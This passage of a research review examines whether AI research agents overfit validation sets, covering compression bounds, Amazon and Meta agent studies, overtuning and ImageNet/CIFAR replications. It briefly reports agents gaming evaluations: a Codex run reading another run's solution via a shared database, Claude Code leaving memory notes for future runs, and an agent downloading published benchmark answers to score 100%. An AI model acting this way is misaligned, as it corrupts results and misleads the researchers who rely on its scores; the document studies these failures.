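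The feedback an agent receives may matter as much as which agent it is. Before building their shortcut tasks, Prasad and colleagues ran Karpathy's original setup with five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and saw no clear cheating, even when they set impossible targets. That setup gives the agent a score but not the correct answers. The ordinary Amazon runs worked the same way, which may be one reason nobody had to stop those agents from memorizing.

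Askarbekuly and colleagues also found that information could pass between runs in ways they had not intended. One Codex run used a shared version-control database to read the unfinished solution of a Claude run. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its own long-term memory. The researchers discarded and repeated the affected runs in the second study.

Such notes matter for the Amazon study because its explorer and reproducer both ran in Claude Code. If the reproducer could read a note from the explorer, it would no longer depend on the short prompt alone, and the token count would be meaningless. The notes in the Quran study had no effect because no run reused an earlier run's directory. The Amazon reproducers also worked in their own directories, and the inflated scores in the stress test did not come back, so such a leak is unlikely there. Checking the agents' memory files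 after each run would rule it out.

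## What the reproducing agent already knows

A 32-token prompt is enough only because the reproducer already knows what its abbreviations mean. A reader who had never heard of the Muon optimizer wouldn't understand "Mu" and would need an explanation such as "replace each weight matrix's momentum-averaged gradient by the nearest orthogonal matrix". A reader who didn't know what a gradient was would need a textbook. Similarly, "QKn" would have to be expanded into a sentence about which vectors to rescale and when.

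Under the theorem, nothing the reader already knows counts toward the description length, as long as that knowledge is independent of the validation set. Claude's knowledge of machine learning probably isn't fully independent, because much of it comes from researchers who tuned their methods on some of the same test sets.

### The referee who fell asleep

Arora and Zhang (2021) faced this difficulty in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* when they estimated how far researchers could have overfitted ImageNet. In the slides for a talk, *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, Arora (2021) puts the number of models tested on ImageNet's held-out images at 10 million to 100 million. There are only 50,000 such images, so the worst-case rate of √(k/n) doesn't rule out any amount of overfitting.

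They instead counted the bits needed to explain a finished model to a referee, who must then rebuild it from the public training data. Counting parameters would be useless, since even a modest network has 20 million. Counting the lines of the model's program doesn't work either, because the program calls code libraries. Arora argues that these have to count too, because programmers wrote them after the test set appeared and may have built in whatever worked well on it.

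The referee must be *informed*, which means knowing everything that was known when the test set was created, and *unbiased*, which means knowing nothing discovered since. Arora and Zhang compare this person to Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in Washington Irving's story. The referee would understand "Train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is older than ImageNet, but not "Use Batch Normalization", because that technique dates from 2015. Batch Normalization may also have become popular partly because it raised scores on the ImageNet test images, in which case a referee who knew about it would already know something about those images.

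The referee starts training from fresh random numbers, and the description has to work for most such starts. The trained parameters are therefore not counted in the description's length.

### Counting the bits for two ImageNet models

Arora and Zhang count the bits in ordinary English in two ways. The first counts 1 bit per character, roughly the information each character gives a reader who predicts text well. The second counts 10 bits per word, enough to pick a word from a vocabulary of 875, the size they take from Simplified Technical English, a restricted language for aircraft maintenance manuals.

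The Amazon researchers turn formulas into diagrams and count the bits needed to describe them. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples, becomes 12 nodes joined by 12 arrows. The arrows take 60 bits and the meanings of the nodes take another 33, so the whole technique takes about 100 bits. The sequence of layers in ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, takes only 86 bits once the referee has a description of its basic block, because most of the sequence's description is instructions to repeat that block.

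The table gives their results for ResNet-152 and a later network, DenseNet-264. A model makes an error here if the right label is not among its five best guesses. The ranges come from the two ways of counting English.

| | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-264 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the 50,000 test images | 4.49% | 5.29% |
| Bits, if the referee knows AlexNet | 426–556 | 362–454 |
| True error at most | 7.39–7.89% | 8.08–8.47% |
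| Bits, if the referee doesn't know AlexNet | 729–1,032 | 741–980 |
| True error at most | 8.49–9.49% | 9.55–10.35% |

AlexNet is the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its designers developed it on the 2010 data and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began, so Arora and Zhang think the referee might be allowed to know AlexNet. That saves several hundred bits, because the later models reused its way of preparing and testing images.

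By these figures, the upper bound on ResNet-152's overfitting is between 2.9 and 5.0 points, even though people had tried millions of models. But the bit counts depend heavily on the counting rules. In the talk, Arora counts about 2,500 bits for a 190-word description of the smaller ResNet-34, more than twice the highest figure for ResNet-152.

The 32-token Amazon prompts are up to 530 bits long, about the same length as Arora and Zhang's descriptions. But Arora and Zhang wrote their descriptions for a reader who has no knowledge from after 2012.

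### What Claude learned after the test sets appeared

Claude is well informed but not unbiased. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, so an unbiased referee for it would know nothing from after that year. The CIFAR-10 prompt that Bertran and colleagues print specifies a "VGG-style CNN with BatchNorm" and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. All three ideas came after 2009, and their inventors or early users tested them on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both. Similarly, the prompt for SST-2, whose film reviews have been public since 2013, specifies DistilBERT, a model from 2019.

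The holdout can't reveal this kind of influence. The validation and holdout halves for CIFAR-10 both come from its 10,000 standard test images, and those for ImageNet both come from its standard evaluation images. The explorer's search doesn't use the holdout half, but researchers have been reporting scores on the full sets for years, and Claude learned from their work. Suppose one method of altering training images became standard partly because it happened to suit those 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and this lucky fit adds half a point to the score. Claude would use the method by habit, both halves would gain about half a point, and the gap between them would stay at zero.

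Field-wide overfitting would also undermine the guarantees, because the list of models that Claude can produce would no longer be independent of the validation set. For the final ImageNet model in the one-bit experiment, the margin was 2.0 points. Replacing Claude with the 2012 referee would make it much wider. If that model's recipe took 1,032 bits to explain, the same as the highest figure for ResNet-152, Arora and Zhang's formula would allow its true error to be about 12 points higher than its error on the 25,000 validation images. That limit would at least cover overfitting by earlier researchers as well as by the agent. (Experiments with new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which a later section covers, address the same question more directly.)

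The objection doesn't apply equally to all eight tasks. For WikiText-103, the standard evaluation text was too short, so the researchers reserved two segments of 5 million tokens from the training text instead. Muon and many of the other tricks in the WikiText prompts owe much to the NanoGPT speedrun, which scores models on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. The sleeping referee would not know these tricks, but knowing them reveals very little about the particular validation segment. Arora and Zhang's cutoff date safely ensures independence, but it is sometimes stricter than necessary.

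The SST-2 scores may also be too high for a reason unrelated to what Claude knew. Bertran and colleagues say the 40,000 examples in its two halves come from the standard evaluation pool, but the benchmark collection they took SST-2 from has fewer than 3,000 evaluation sentences. Most of the 40,000 are therefore probably phrases from the standard training data, many of which are fragments of the same sentences. If fragments of one sentence landed in the training set and in both halves, the scores on both halves would be inflated.

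### Could Claude have memorized the answers?

Claude might also have seen the validation examples themselves during its original training. Bertran and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the explorer improved gradually and the reproducers did worse with very short prompts. Roth gives the same two reasons in the post.

These arguments work well against a memorized strategy but less well against knowledge of the validation set. An agent that tried well-known tricks one after another would improve gradually even if earlier researchers had selected those tricks using the same images. The drop at short lengths comes from WikiText-103, one of the tasks where field-wide overfitting is least likely. A model that had memorized the whole pool would do well on both halves, so it could also produce the small validation–holdout gaps that the researchers cite.

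A more practical reason to doubt that memorized answers played a part is that a training script produces the finished classifiers. Remembered labels could help only if the explorer wrote them into that script or added them to the training data, and anyone reading the saved code could find them there. A habit that Claude picked up from the literature could not be detected this way, because it looks like ordinary good practice.

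Downloaded models could also leak information about the validation examples, since their makers may have trained on them. Bertran and colleagues therefore banned pretrained models on tasks where this was a risk, such as ImageNet. The ban excludes other people's trained parameters, but the agent can still use their training recipes.

Two tasks used pretrained models. The one about preferred chatbot replies builds on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, three years before those replies were published, so GPT-2 can't have learned from them. It is less clear that DistilBERT, used in the other task, had no advantage from earlier exposure. Its developers trained it on books and Wikipedia, not on labelled film reviews, but they evaluated it on SST-2, a set of such reviews.

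Bertran and colleagues concede that their arguments don't fully settle the matter. The remedy they name is data collected after the language model's training has ended, which would deal with both memorized examples and field-wide overfitting. Where Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who fell asleep before the test set existed, this remedy uses a test set that didn't exist until the referee had finished learning. Researchers can't always collect new data, though. Arora and Zhang wanted an estimate partly for subjects such as finance, where some events happen only once.

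One of the eight tasks, Gene-Expr, already comes close to this remedy because its data is synthetic. A program generates the samples from a few hidden factors and then makes 8% of the labels wrong. No earlier researcher could have tuned a method on these samples, and Claude can't have read about them. The program is part of prepare.py, a file the explorer is told to read, so an agent might have worked out the hidden rule or even regenerated the validation data. The final accuracy of about 75% suggests it did neither, because knowing the rule would have allowed about 92%.

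The reproducers matched even the later Gene-Expr checkpoints, which performed far better than anything a blank prompt produced. This is the study's best evidence that short descriptions work without help from contaminated knowledge, although it comes from one artificial task.

### New ideas take longer to describe

If a strategy relies on something the reproducing agent doesn't know, the prompt has to explain it. Under Arora and Zhang's rules, the explanation of Muon at the start of this section takes 88 to 110 bits, while the abbreviation "Mu" takes at most about 17. The explanation would also fill nearly half of a 32-token prompt. The Amazon finding may therefore hold best for strategies that recombine known methods, which have short names.

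One new idea would weaken the guarantee only slightly. With 5,000 examples, adding 100 bits to a full 32-token prompt raises the limit on the gap from 19.6 to 21.3 points. ResNet-152 was a real advance in 2015, yet Arora and Zhang could explain it to someone from 2012 in at most 1,032 bits. A strategy would be hard to compress if it depended on many new details with no common principle.

Novelty is a bigger problem when compression is used to test for overfitting. An explorer might discover a technique that works just as well on new data but takes 200 tokens to explain. A reproducer with a 32-token prompt would then fail to match the explorer's result, and the test would flag a real discovery as overfitting. The same technique might pass a few years later, with no change to the explorer's model, once people had named it and a newer language model had been trained on text about it.

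### How far agents go beyond known methods

Several 2026 studies are relevant to whether agents find such techniques. None measured description length, so the link to compression is an inference.

The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated seven frontier models on 36 long research and development tasks. The strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques, and new methods were rare. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from a contest to train a CIFAR-10 classifier as fast as possible. Two models improved on their starting program by about 23%, mostly by cutting the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, a change that can be described in a token or two.

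In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI describe InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The target is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. The evaluation has only one target, and both models already have successors.

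Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. But the grades are for the quality of the work as a whole, and a competent employee's report doesn't need to contain a new idea.

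In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded how people and agents revise their programs in Kaggle competitions. The researchers counted "pivots", edits that change the main model, the data representation, the objective or the validation method, in seven competitions that both people and agents had worked on. People pivoted in 25% of their edits, OpenAI's Codex in 9%, and the evolutionary search agent MLEvolve in 58%, though MLEvolve's pivots brought no net gain. The best human competitors also returned to approaches they had dropped, which Codex did once and MLEvolve never did. Both agents ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so agents using stronger models may behave differently.

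Switching from one famous network to another counts as a pivot, but it requires no new idea and changes only a name in the description. A narrow search can still produce a long description. Codex spent many of its edits adjusting the weights in an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Ten weights with three digits each take about 100 bits, as much as explaining batch normalization from scratch, and they can overfit if the agent sets them by validation score.

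Skill at research doesn't require new methods either. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments on eight fixed research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. An agent could do this by choosing well among known techniques, and its final strategy might fit into a short prompt.

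InnovationEval also happens to show how the reader's knowledge changes description length. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of the technique without mentioning where the idea came from. The name is enough to identify the method to Astra, but Fable 5 would need an explanation. The models that had memorized the paper still did not match the original result, nor did Fable 5 when given the full text. A reproducer can therefore fail by carrying out a strategy badly, even with a long description. Giving both models the same SDPO prompts, from the name alone to a full explanation, would help separate what each knows from what it can do.

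## Studies in which research agents score worse on new data

In Amazon's one-bit runs, validation and holdout scores stayed within 1.9 points of each other. Other researchers have reported agents whose scores drop much more on new data. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, concluded in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025) that their agents showed "systematic overfitting". Much of the same team re-examined that conclusion in 2026 and largely withdrew it.

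### Medals the agents could have won

Toledo and colleagues ran their agents for 24 hours on each of 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. They mostly used the language model DeepSeek R1. An agent wrote initial programs, kept revising them, and submitted the one with the highest validation score. It earned a medal if its test score would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

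The agent's own programs computed these validation scores by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled data into five parts, trained five times with a different part left out each time, and averaged the scores on the parts left out. Another language model, GPT-4o, then read the score from each program's printed output.

To measure how much this procedure hurt performance, the researchers first let the search run as usual but chose the final program by its test score. This raised the medal rate, the share of attempts that win a medal, by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. They then used test scores to guide the whole search as well. The total gain was 9.4 points for an agent using Monte Carlo tree search, which spends some effort on less promising programs in case they lead to better ones. It was 12.4 points for an evolutionary agent, and 15 and 16.6 points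 for two greedy agents, which always revise the current best program.

Changing only the final choice of program gave the tree-search and evolutionary agents the whole gain, and the greedy agents more than 60% of it. So the searches had often produced better programs that the agents failed to pick. Over the 24 hours, one greedy agent's medal rate kept rising when judged by its own validation scores, while its real medal rate levelled off and then dipped slightly. Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting because the agents kept improving their validation scores without doing better on the test.

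However, the 9 to 13 points are the difference between the agent's choice and the best choice possible after seeing the results, not the gap between validation and holdout scores. Part of that difference is luck, because the same test scores are used to pick the program and award the medal. Medals also exaggerate small differences, since a tiny change in score can move a program across the threshold.

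### Fifty equally good models

Luck alone can make an agent's best model score worse on new data. Suppose an agent trains 50 models that are all exactly 94% accurate on new data and make their errors independently. On 5,000 validation examples, a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.34 points. The highest of 50 scores lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 94.8%. On a holdout, it drops back to 94% on average. With only 500 validation examples, the standard deviation is 1.06 points and the winner scores about 96.4%.

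This inflation doesn't require adaptive reuse, and it depends much more on the size of the validation set than on the number of models. With a validation set of 5,000 examples, training 500 models instead of 50 raises the inflation only from 0.8 points to 1.0.

The inflated score does no harm here, because all 50 models are equally good. But suppose one of them has a true accuracy of 94.5%. It gets the highest score about one time in four on 5,000 examples, but only about one time in twenty on 500, which is not much better than picking a model at random. An agent that uses a noisy score to choose among many similar programs will therefore often submit the wrong one, even if it has not fitted anything to the validation set.

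Choosing a model by test score benefits from the same luck. If all 50 models are equally good, choosing the best on 5,000 test examples raises the reported test score by 0.8 points without finding a better model. The gain of 9 to 13 points in medal rate is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could have achieved. Toledo and colleagues also found that submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best result added about 10 points. Some of that gain is also luck, because only the best of three test scores counts.

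Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance than in this example. The 0.8 and 2.4 points are therefore probably high estimates for 50 equally good candidates.

### Moving the scoring outside the agent

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested whether noisy scores, rather than overfitting, had held back the earlier agents. Their new agent used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and ran an evolutionary search on eight GPUs for 72 hours. They tested it on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs per competition.

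The researchers split the labelled data before each search and kept the split fixed. The agent could train on 80% of the data. A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, the search set, and returned only the score. The researchers used the last 10% only to choose the final model after the search. They call this hidden consistent evaluation. For comparison, they also ran the agent the old way, with programs that made their own data splits and reported their own scores.

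The table gives the average percentile rank among the human entrants on the test set, where 100 means first place.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden, external scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the difference at 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, slightly less than the scores in their results table imply. By either calculation, the difference is several times the standard error of each score, which is about 4 points. With self-reported scores, performance stagnated after the first day. It fell by half a point, which is well within the noise, and the medal rate rose by a point over the same period.

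The first column shows that the agent with external scoring was already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, a difference the researchers do not discuss. If the self-scoring agent had suffered mainly from gradual overfitting, the difference should have started small and grown. Instead, most of it was there almost from the start, which fits better with scores that were unreliable from the beginning.

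Scores can be unreliable because programs split the data differently. If two equally good models with 94% accuracy are scored on different sets of 500 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation falls to 0.9 points if they are scored on the same 500 examples and exactly one model is right on 4% of them. Cross-validation that covers all the labelled data reduces this problem. A program with a lucky split also keeps its high score, so the agent continues to build on that program.

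Bugs can distort scores even more. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, one agent's program stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned a log-loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would keep ranking the program first. The program would get the same score on any data, so it has not fitted the validation examples.

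### Was there any overfitting left?

To check for overfitting to the search set itself, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final model using either the search set, which had guided the whole run, or the untouched 10%. The results differed only marginally, and test performance kept rising with both methods. The team concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorized their data.

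The comparison supports this conclusion less directly than it seems to, because both methods chose from the same candidates, all shaped by feedback from the search set. If they had all overfitted to it, choosing by score on the untouched set could not have found a better one. A more direct test would compare each candidate's scores on the two sets, which the researchers' system computed for every candidate. Rising test performance doesn't rule out overfitting either, because a search can overfit and still make progress. It does show that any overfitting was too weak to cancel the gains within 72 hours on eight GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

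Choosing the final model by test score would still have added only about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. Some of that gain must be luck on the test set, as in the example of the fifty models.

The experiment also fixed the split, moved the scoring outside the agent's code, hid the labels and reserved separate data for the final choice, all at the same time. The two ways of making that choice gave similar results, which suggests that the reserved data mattered little, but the study does not separate the effects of the other three changes.

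Hiding labels also helps only if an agent can't find them elsewhere. The same agent downloaded the published answers to a benchmark of questions about financial reports and scored 100%.

### Gaps under different search strategies

The two Meta studies measured medals and ranks, while *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between validation and test results directly. Six agents each attempted 18 research tasks three times, for a total of 324 runs of 100 steps each. All the agents used GPT-5.4, and the same software edited the code and computed the scores. The agents never had access to test results.

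For each run, the researchers calculated the final program's improvement over the starting program on both the validation data and the test data. They divided each improvement by the range of possible scores, so 0.01 corresponds to one percentage point of accuracy. The gap is the absolute difference between the two results.

| Agent | Search strategy | Average gap | Average test improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
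| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search that expands the best program | 0.025 | 0.193 |
| AIDE | Tree search with separate debugging steps | 0.027 | 0.178 |
| Autoresearch | Keep or revert each edit | 0.033 | 0.192 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, each developed alone | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.045 | 0.151 |

Autoresearch is Karpathy's method, which Amazon's explorer closely resembles. Autoresearch's average gap of 0.033 would be 3.3 points on a task scored by accuracy, more than the largest gap in Amazon's one-bit runs. The average gap is about a sixth of the average test improvement, so most of the progress was still real.

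The gaps also overstate overfitting. Zou and colleagues average absolute differences, so a run that scores higher on the test data than on the validation data still raises the average gap. Chance alone therefore produces a positive gap. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its scores on two separate sets of 1,000 examples differ by about 1.4 points on average. Some tasks also require models to work on unfamiliar kinds of data, where validation and test scores can diverge without overfitting.

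Runs with larger gaps did not do worse on the test data. The rank correlation between gap and test improvement was 0.097 and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Programs that improve a lot can also have larger gaps, which may hide a harmful effect of overfitting.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, another benchmark, released in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 tasks. After every submission, a separate program gives the agent a validation score, but the agent never sees its score on the hidden test. On average, hidden-test scores kept improving throughout the 24 hours, much as they did for Meta's agent with external scoring. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 was trying to speed up a language model on ordinary processors, and its hidden-test score fell when a new submission became the best on validation. Bespoke Labs uses this run to illustrate possible overfitting but warns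 that a gap between validation and test scores does not prove it. Speed measurements also vary from run to run.

Bespoke Labs also ran a test similar to Amazon's output compression. It condensed the lessons of earlier research runs into a single sentence and gave that to an agent as a hint for a shorter run of 200 turns. Across 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's average hidden-test reward from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 for its full research run. Muse Spark 1.3's reward rose from 0.403 to 0.447, compared with 0.449 for its full run. The hint therefore recovered about 70% of the full run's gain for Opus and almost all of it for Muse. This independently supports the idea that much of what an agent learns can be stated briefly, and Bespoke measured the share of the gain recovered instead of using a lenient pass mark.

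### Overtuning with small validation sets

Long before language models could write code, researchers met the same problem in hyperparameter optimization, the automatic search for good settings such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish several easily confused quantities. The hypothetical search below shows how they differ.

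| Order | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | New best on validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 89.5% | Yes |
| B | 91.0% | 90.5% | Yes |
| C | 90.8% | 91.0% | No |
| D | 91.5% | 90.0% | Yes |

The search ends with D. Its validation score is 1.5 points higher than its test score, and Bertran and colleagues report this kind of gap for their agents. Overtuning is how far D's test score falls below that of the best earlier leader, here 0.5 points below B. Test regret is how far it falls below the best test score of anything the search tried, here 1 point below C. The gain that Toledo and colleagues found from choosing the final program by test score is a form of test regret.

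The search improved test accuracy by 1 point between A and B and then lost half of that, so its *relative* overtuning is 50%. Schneider and colleagues calculated this percentage for runs from seven earlier studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. But about 10% lost more than the whole gain, so their final settings did worse than the first ones tried.

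Overtuning was less common with more data. In the most closely analysed study, each search tried 500 random settings on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. The odds of any overtuning were roughly half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. For a simple linear classifier with a fifth of the data held back for validation, the final validation–test gap estimated by a statistical model is about 3.0 points with 500 examples and 0.5 with 5,000. For CatBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees, the estimated gaps are about 5.1 and 2.5 points. Longer searches overtuned more, but the effect levelled off.

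These settings have very short descriptions. A random search draws them without looking at the validation scores, so identifying the best of 500 takes only 9 bits. For a choice among 500 settings, the theorem behind Amazon's explanation still allows a gap of 22 points with 100 validation examples and 7 points with 1,000. Overtuning is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it shows that a short description is not enough to prevent overfitting if the validation set is much smaller than Amazon's.

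Bertran and colleagues describe their stress test as an agentic version of overtuning. The comparison is loose, because overtuning can happen with scores alone, without access to the validation data. A closer test would repeat the ordinary runs with validation sets of 100 to 1,000 examples.

Random search can't overfit adaptively, because earlier scores don't influence later settings. The evidence is mixed for methods that learn from earlier scores. Schneider and colleagues describe a study by Schröder and co-workers on 64 datasets, in which one such method had larger gaps between validation and test scores than random search did. The difference grew with the number of trials. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap due to selection, but the adaptive part could persist. In contrast, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports little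 adaptive overfitting in searches of 200 trials. Validation and test results improved together for all the methods it compares, with only minor gaps late in the search.

### A search with six validation cases

An appendix to *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an agent that overfitted severely without training any large model. The researchers wanted to estimate how well a new AI model would do on a set of 107 computer-use tasks by testing it on only 32 of them. They gave a coding agent the full results of six models and let it search for the best 32 tasks and the best way to extrapolate from them. The agent tested each method by fitting it to five models' results and predicting the sixth's, repeating this until each model had been left out once, and it received the average prediction error.

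Across 34 candidate methods, this validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. All the apparent progress was overfitting, since the error on a seventh model, which the agent never had data on, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Here the description was long compared with the data. Choosing 32 tasks out of 107 takes about 91 bits, before counting any changes to the formula. Shrinking six prediction errors by a factor of about 240 takes roughly 8 bits each, or 48 bits in total. The choice of tasks alone therefore gave the agent more than enough freedom to fit the six known models, and it had the results it needed to do so. This is one case with one held-out model, but it is the kind of failure that the compression account predicts.

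### How far the results agree

| Study | What the search score was based on | Who computed it | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | 5,000 to 50,000 examples (classification) | Experimenters' software | Validation–holdout gap, one-bit runs | 0.0–1.9 points |
| Toledo and colleagues | Cross-validation on training data | The agent's programs | Medals gained by choosing on test scores | 9–13 points |
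| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | A fixed 10% of the labelled data | Separate software | Percentile rank gained by choosing on test scores | About 4 points |
| Zou and colleagues | Varies by task | Shared software | Absolute difference in improvement | 0.025–0.045 |
| Schneider and colleagues | As few as 100 examples | Tuning software | Runs that lost all their gain | About 10% |
| *cua-speedrun* | Six models | Experimenters' procedure | Error on a seventh model | 4.00, against 0.01 on validation |

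Much of the apparent conflict comes from the last two columns. The 9 to 13 points reported by Toledo and colleagues and the 1.9 points reported by Bertran and colleagues measure different things, so both could be true of the same agent. An agent can have a tiny gap between its validation and holdout scores and still miss a medal by choosing the worse of two similar programs.

Validation size and the source of the scores explain much of the remaining difference. The Amazon agents had large, fixed validation sets and reliable external scores, and Meta's agents also kept improving under those conditions. The number of candidates explains less, since the agent with six validation cases overfitted within 34 attempts, while some of Amazon's searches ran for several hundred iterations with little sign of overfitting.

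A change of data source can also look like overfitting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team of agents tried to make a language model resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. The agents received scores from a single benchmark, and their best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on it. The method closed only 2.0% of the distance on a second benchmark for the same problem, and on a third it lowered the score (−11.9%). It was too specific to the first benchmark, but it might have scored just as well on new examples from that benchmark.

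In the study by Toledo and colleagues, greedy agents had the most to gain from test scores, but in FML-bench, evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search had the largest gaps. The two studies used different measures, tasks and language models, so it isn't clear which strategies overfit more. It is also unknown how much of the 4 points left under external scoring is luck.

None of these studies measured how long the agents' strategies were. One winning solution in the second Meta study, for a contest to restore missing words, used one language model to find the gap in the sentence and another to fill it, which is easy to summarize. Other solutions combined several models with tuned weights and thresholds, which take longer to describe. Running Amazon's compressor and reproducer on these programs would show whether those with longer descriptions lose more on new data. The same test could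 compare programs from the self-scoring and externally scored runs. If their descriptions are about equally long, description length can't explain the gap of 15 to 20 points between them, and reliable scoring must have caused it.

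## Human benchmark research and rival explanations

Roth ends the Amazon post by suggesting that human researchers' benchmark gains may carry over to new data for the same reason the agents' gains do, which is that the recipes that work are simple. Most of the evidence that human researchers' gains carry over comes from two 2019 studies. The models in those studies are long out of date, and by the end of that year researchers had already proposed several other explanations for the results.

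### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for about ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers did the job of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images of about the same age as the originals from the photo site Flickr and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed.

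Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If later models had improved mainly by overfitting to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

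Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they built a second ImageNet set from the photographs that the workers had most often matched to their class. Average accuracy on this set was 14 points higher than on the main new set and 2 points higher than on the original.

A slope above 1 doesn't rule out overfitting, because harder images would produce one anyway. A nearly perfect model has few borderline images to lose. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that allows for this, in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and difficulties follow a normal curve. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier moves the same distance along the curve. The last column below gives the predictions for the other four classifiers when that distance is set from ResNet-110 alone.

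| CIFAR-10 model | Original test set | New test set | Predicted from harder images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | (used to set the distance) |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.3% |

All the predictions are within a point of the real scores. The best model, which had the most chance to benefit from earlier test scores, does slightly better than predicted. With only 2,000 new images, each score is uncertain by about a point, so a little extra overfitting by the best models is still possible. On ImageNet, the same calculation starting from AlexNet predicts 73.7% for the model with the highest original score, which got 72.2%. The shortfall could come from slight overfitting, or from the new images varying more or less in difficulty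 than the old ones.

Neither calculation would detect overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same amount, because harder images would have the same effect. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling out such overfitting probably requires new data truly drawn from the same source.

These results are also relevant to the worry that Claude's habits come from researchers who tuned their methods on the same images Amazon used. For methods up to 2018, the benefit of that tuning seems to have been small, unless it was the same for all of them. Scoring the Amazon agents' CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images would be an easy way to extend the check.

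### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder images. Contestants upload predictions for a whole test set, which Kaggle has divided at random into a public and a private part. They see their public score after each submission, but the private scores stay hidden until the deadline and decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It compared scores rather than ranks because chance alone can reorder entries that are nearly tied.

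In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences. One had a split that was not properly random, and the other four had very little data in at least one part of the test set, such as 90 public examples or recordings from only seven people.

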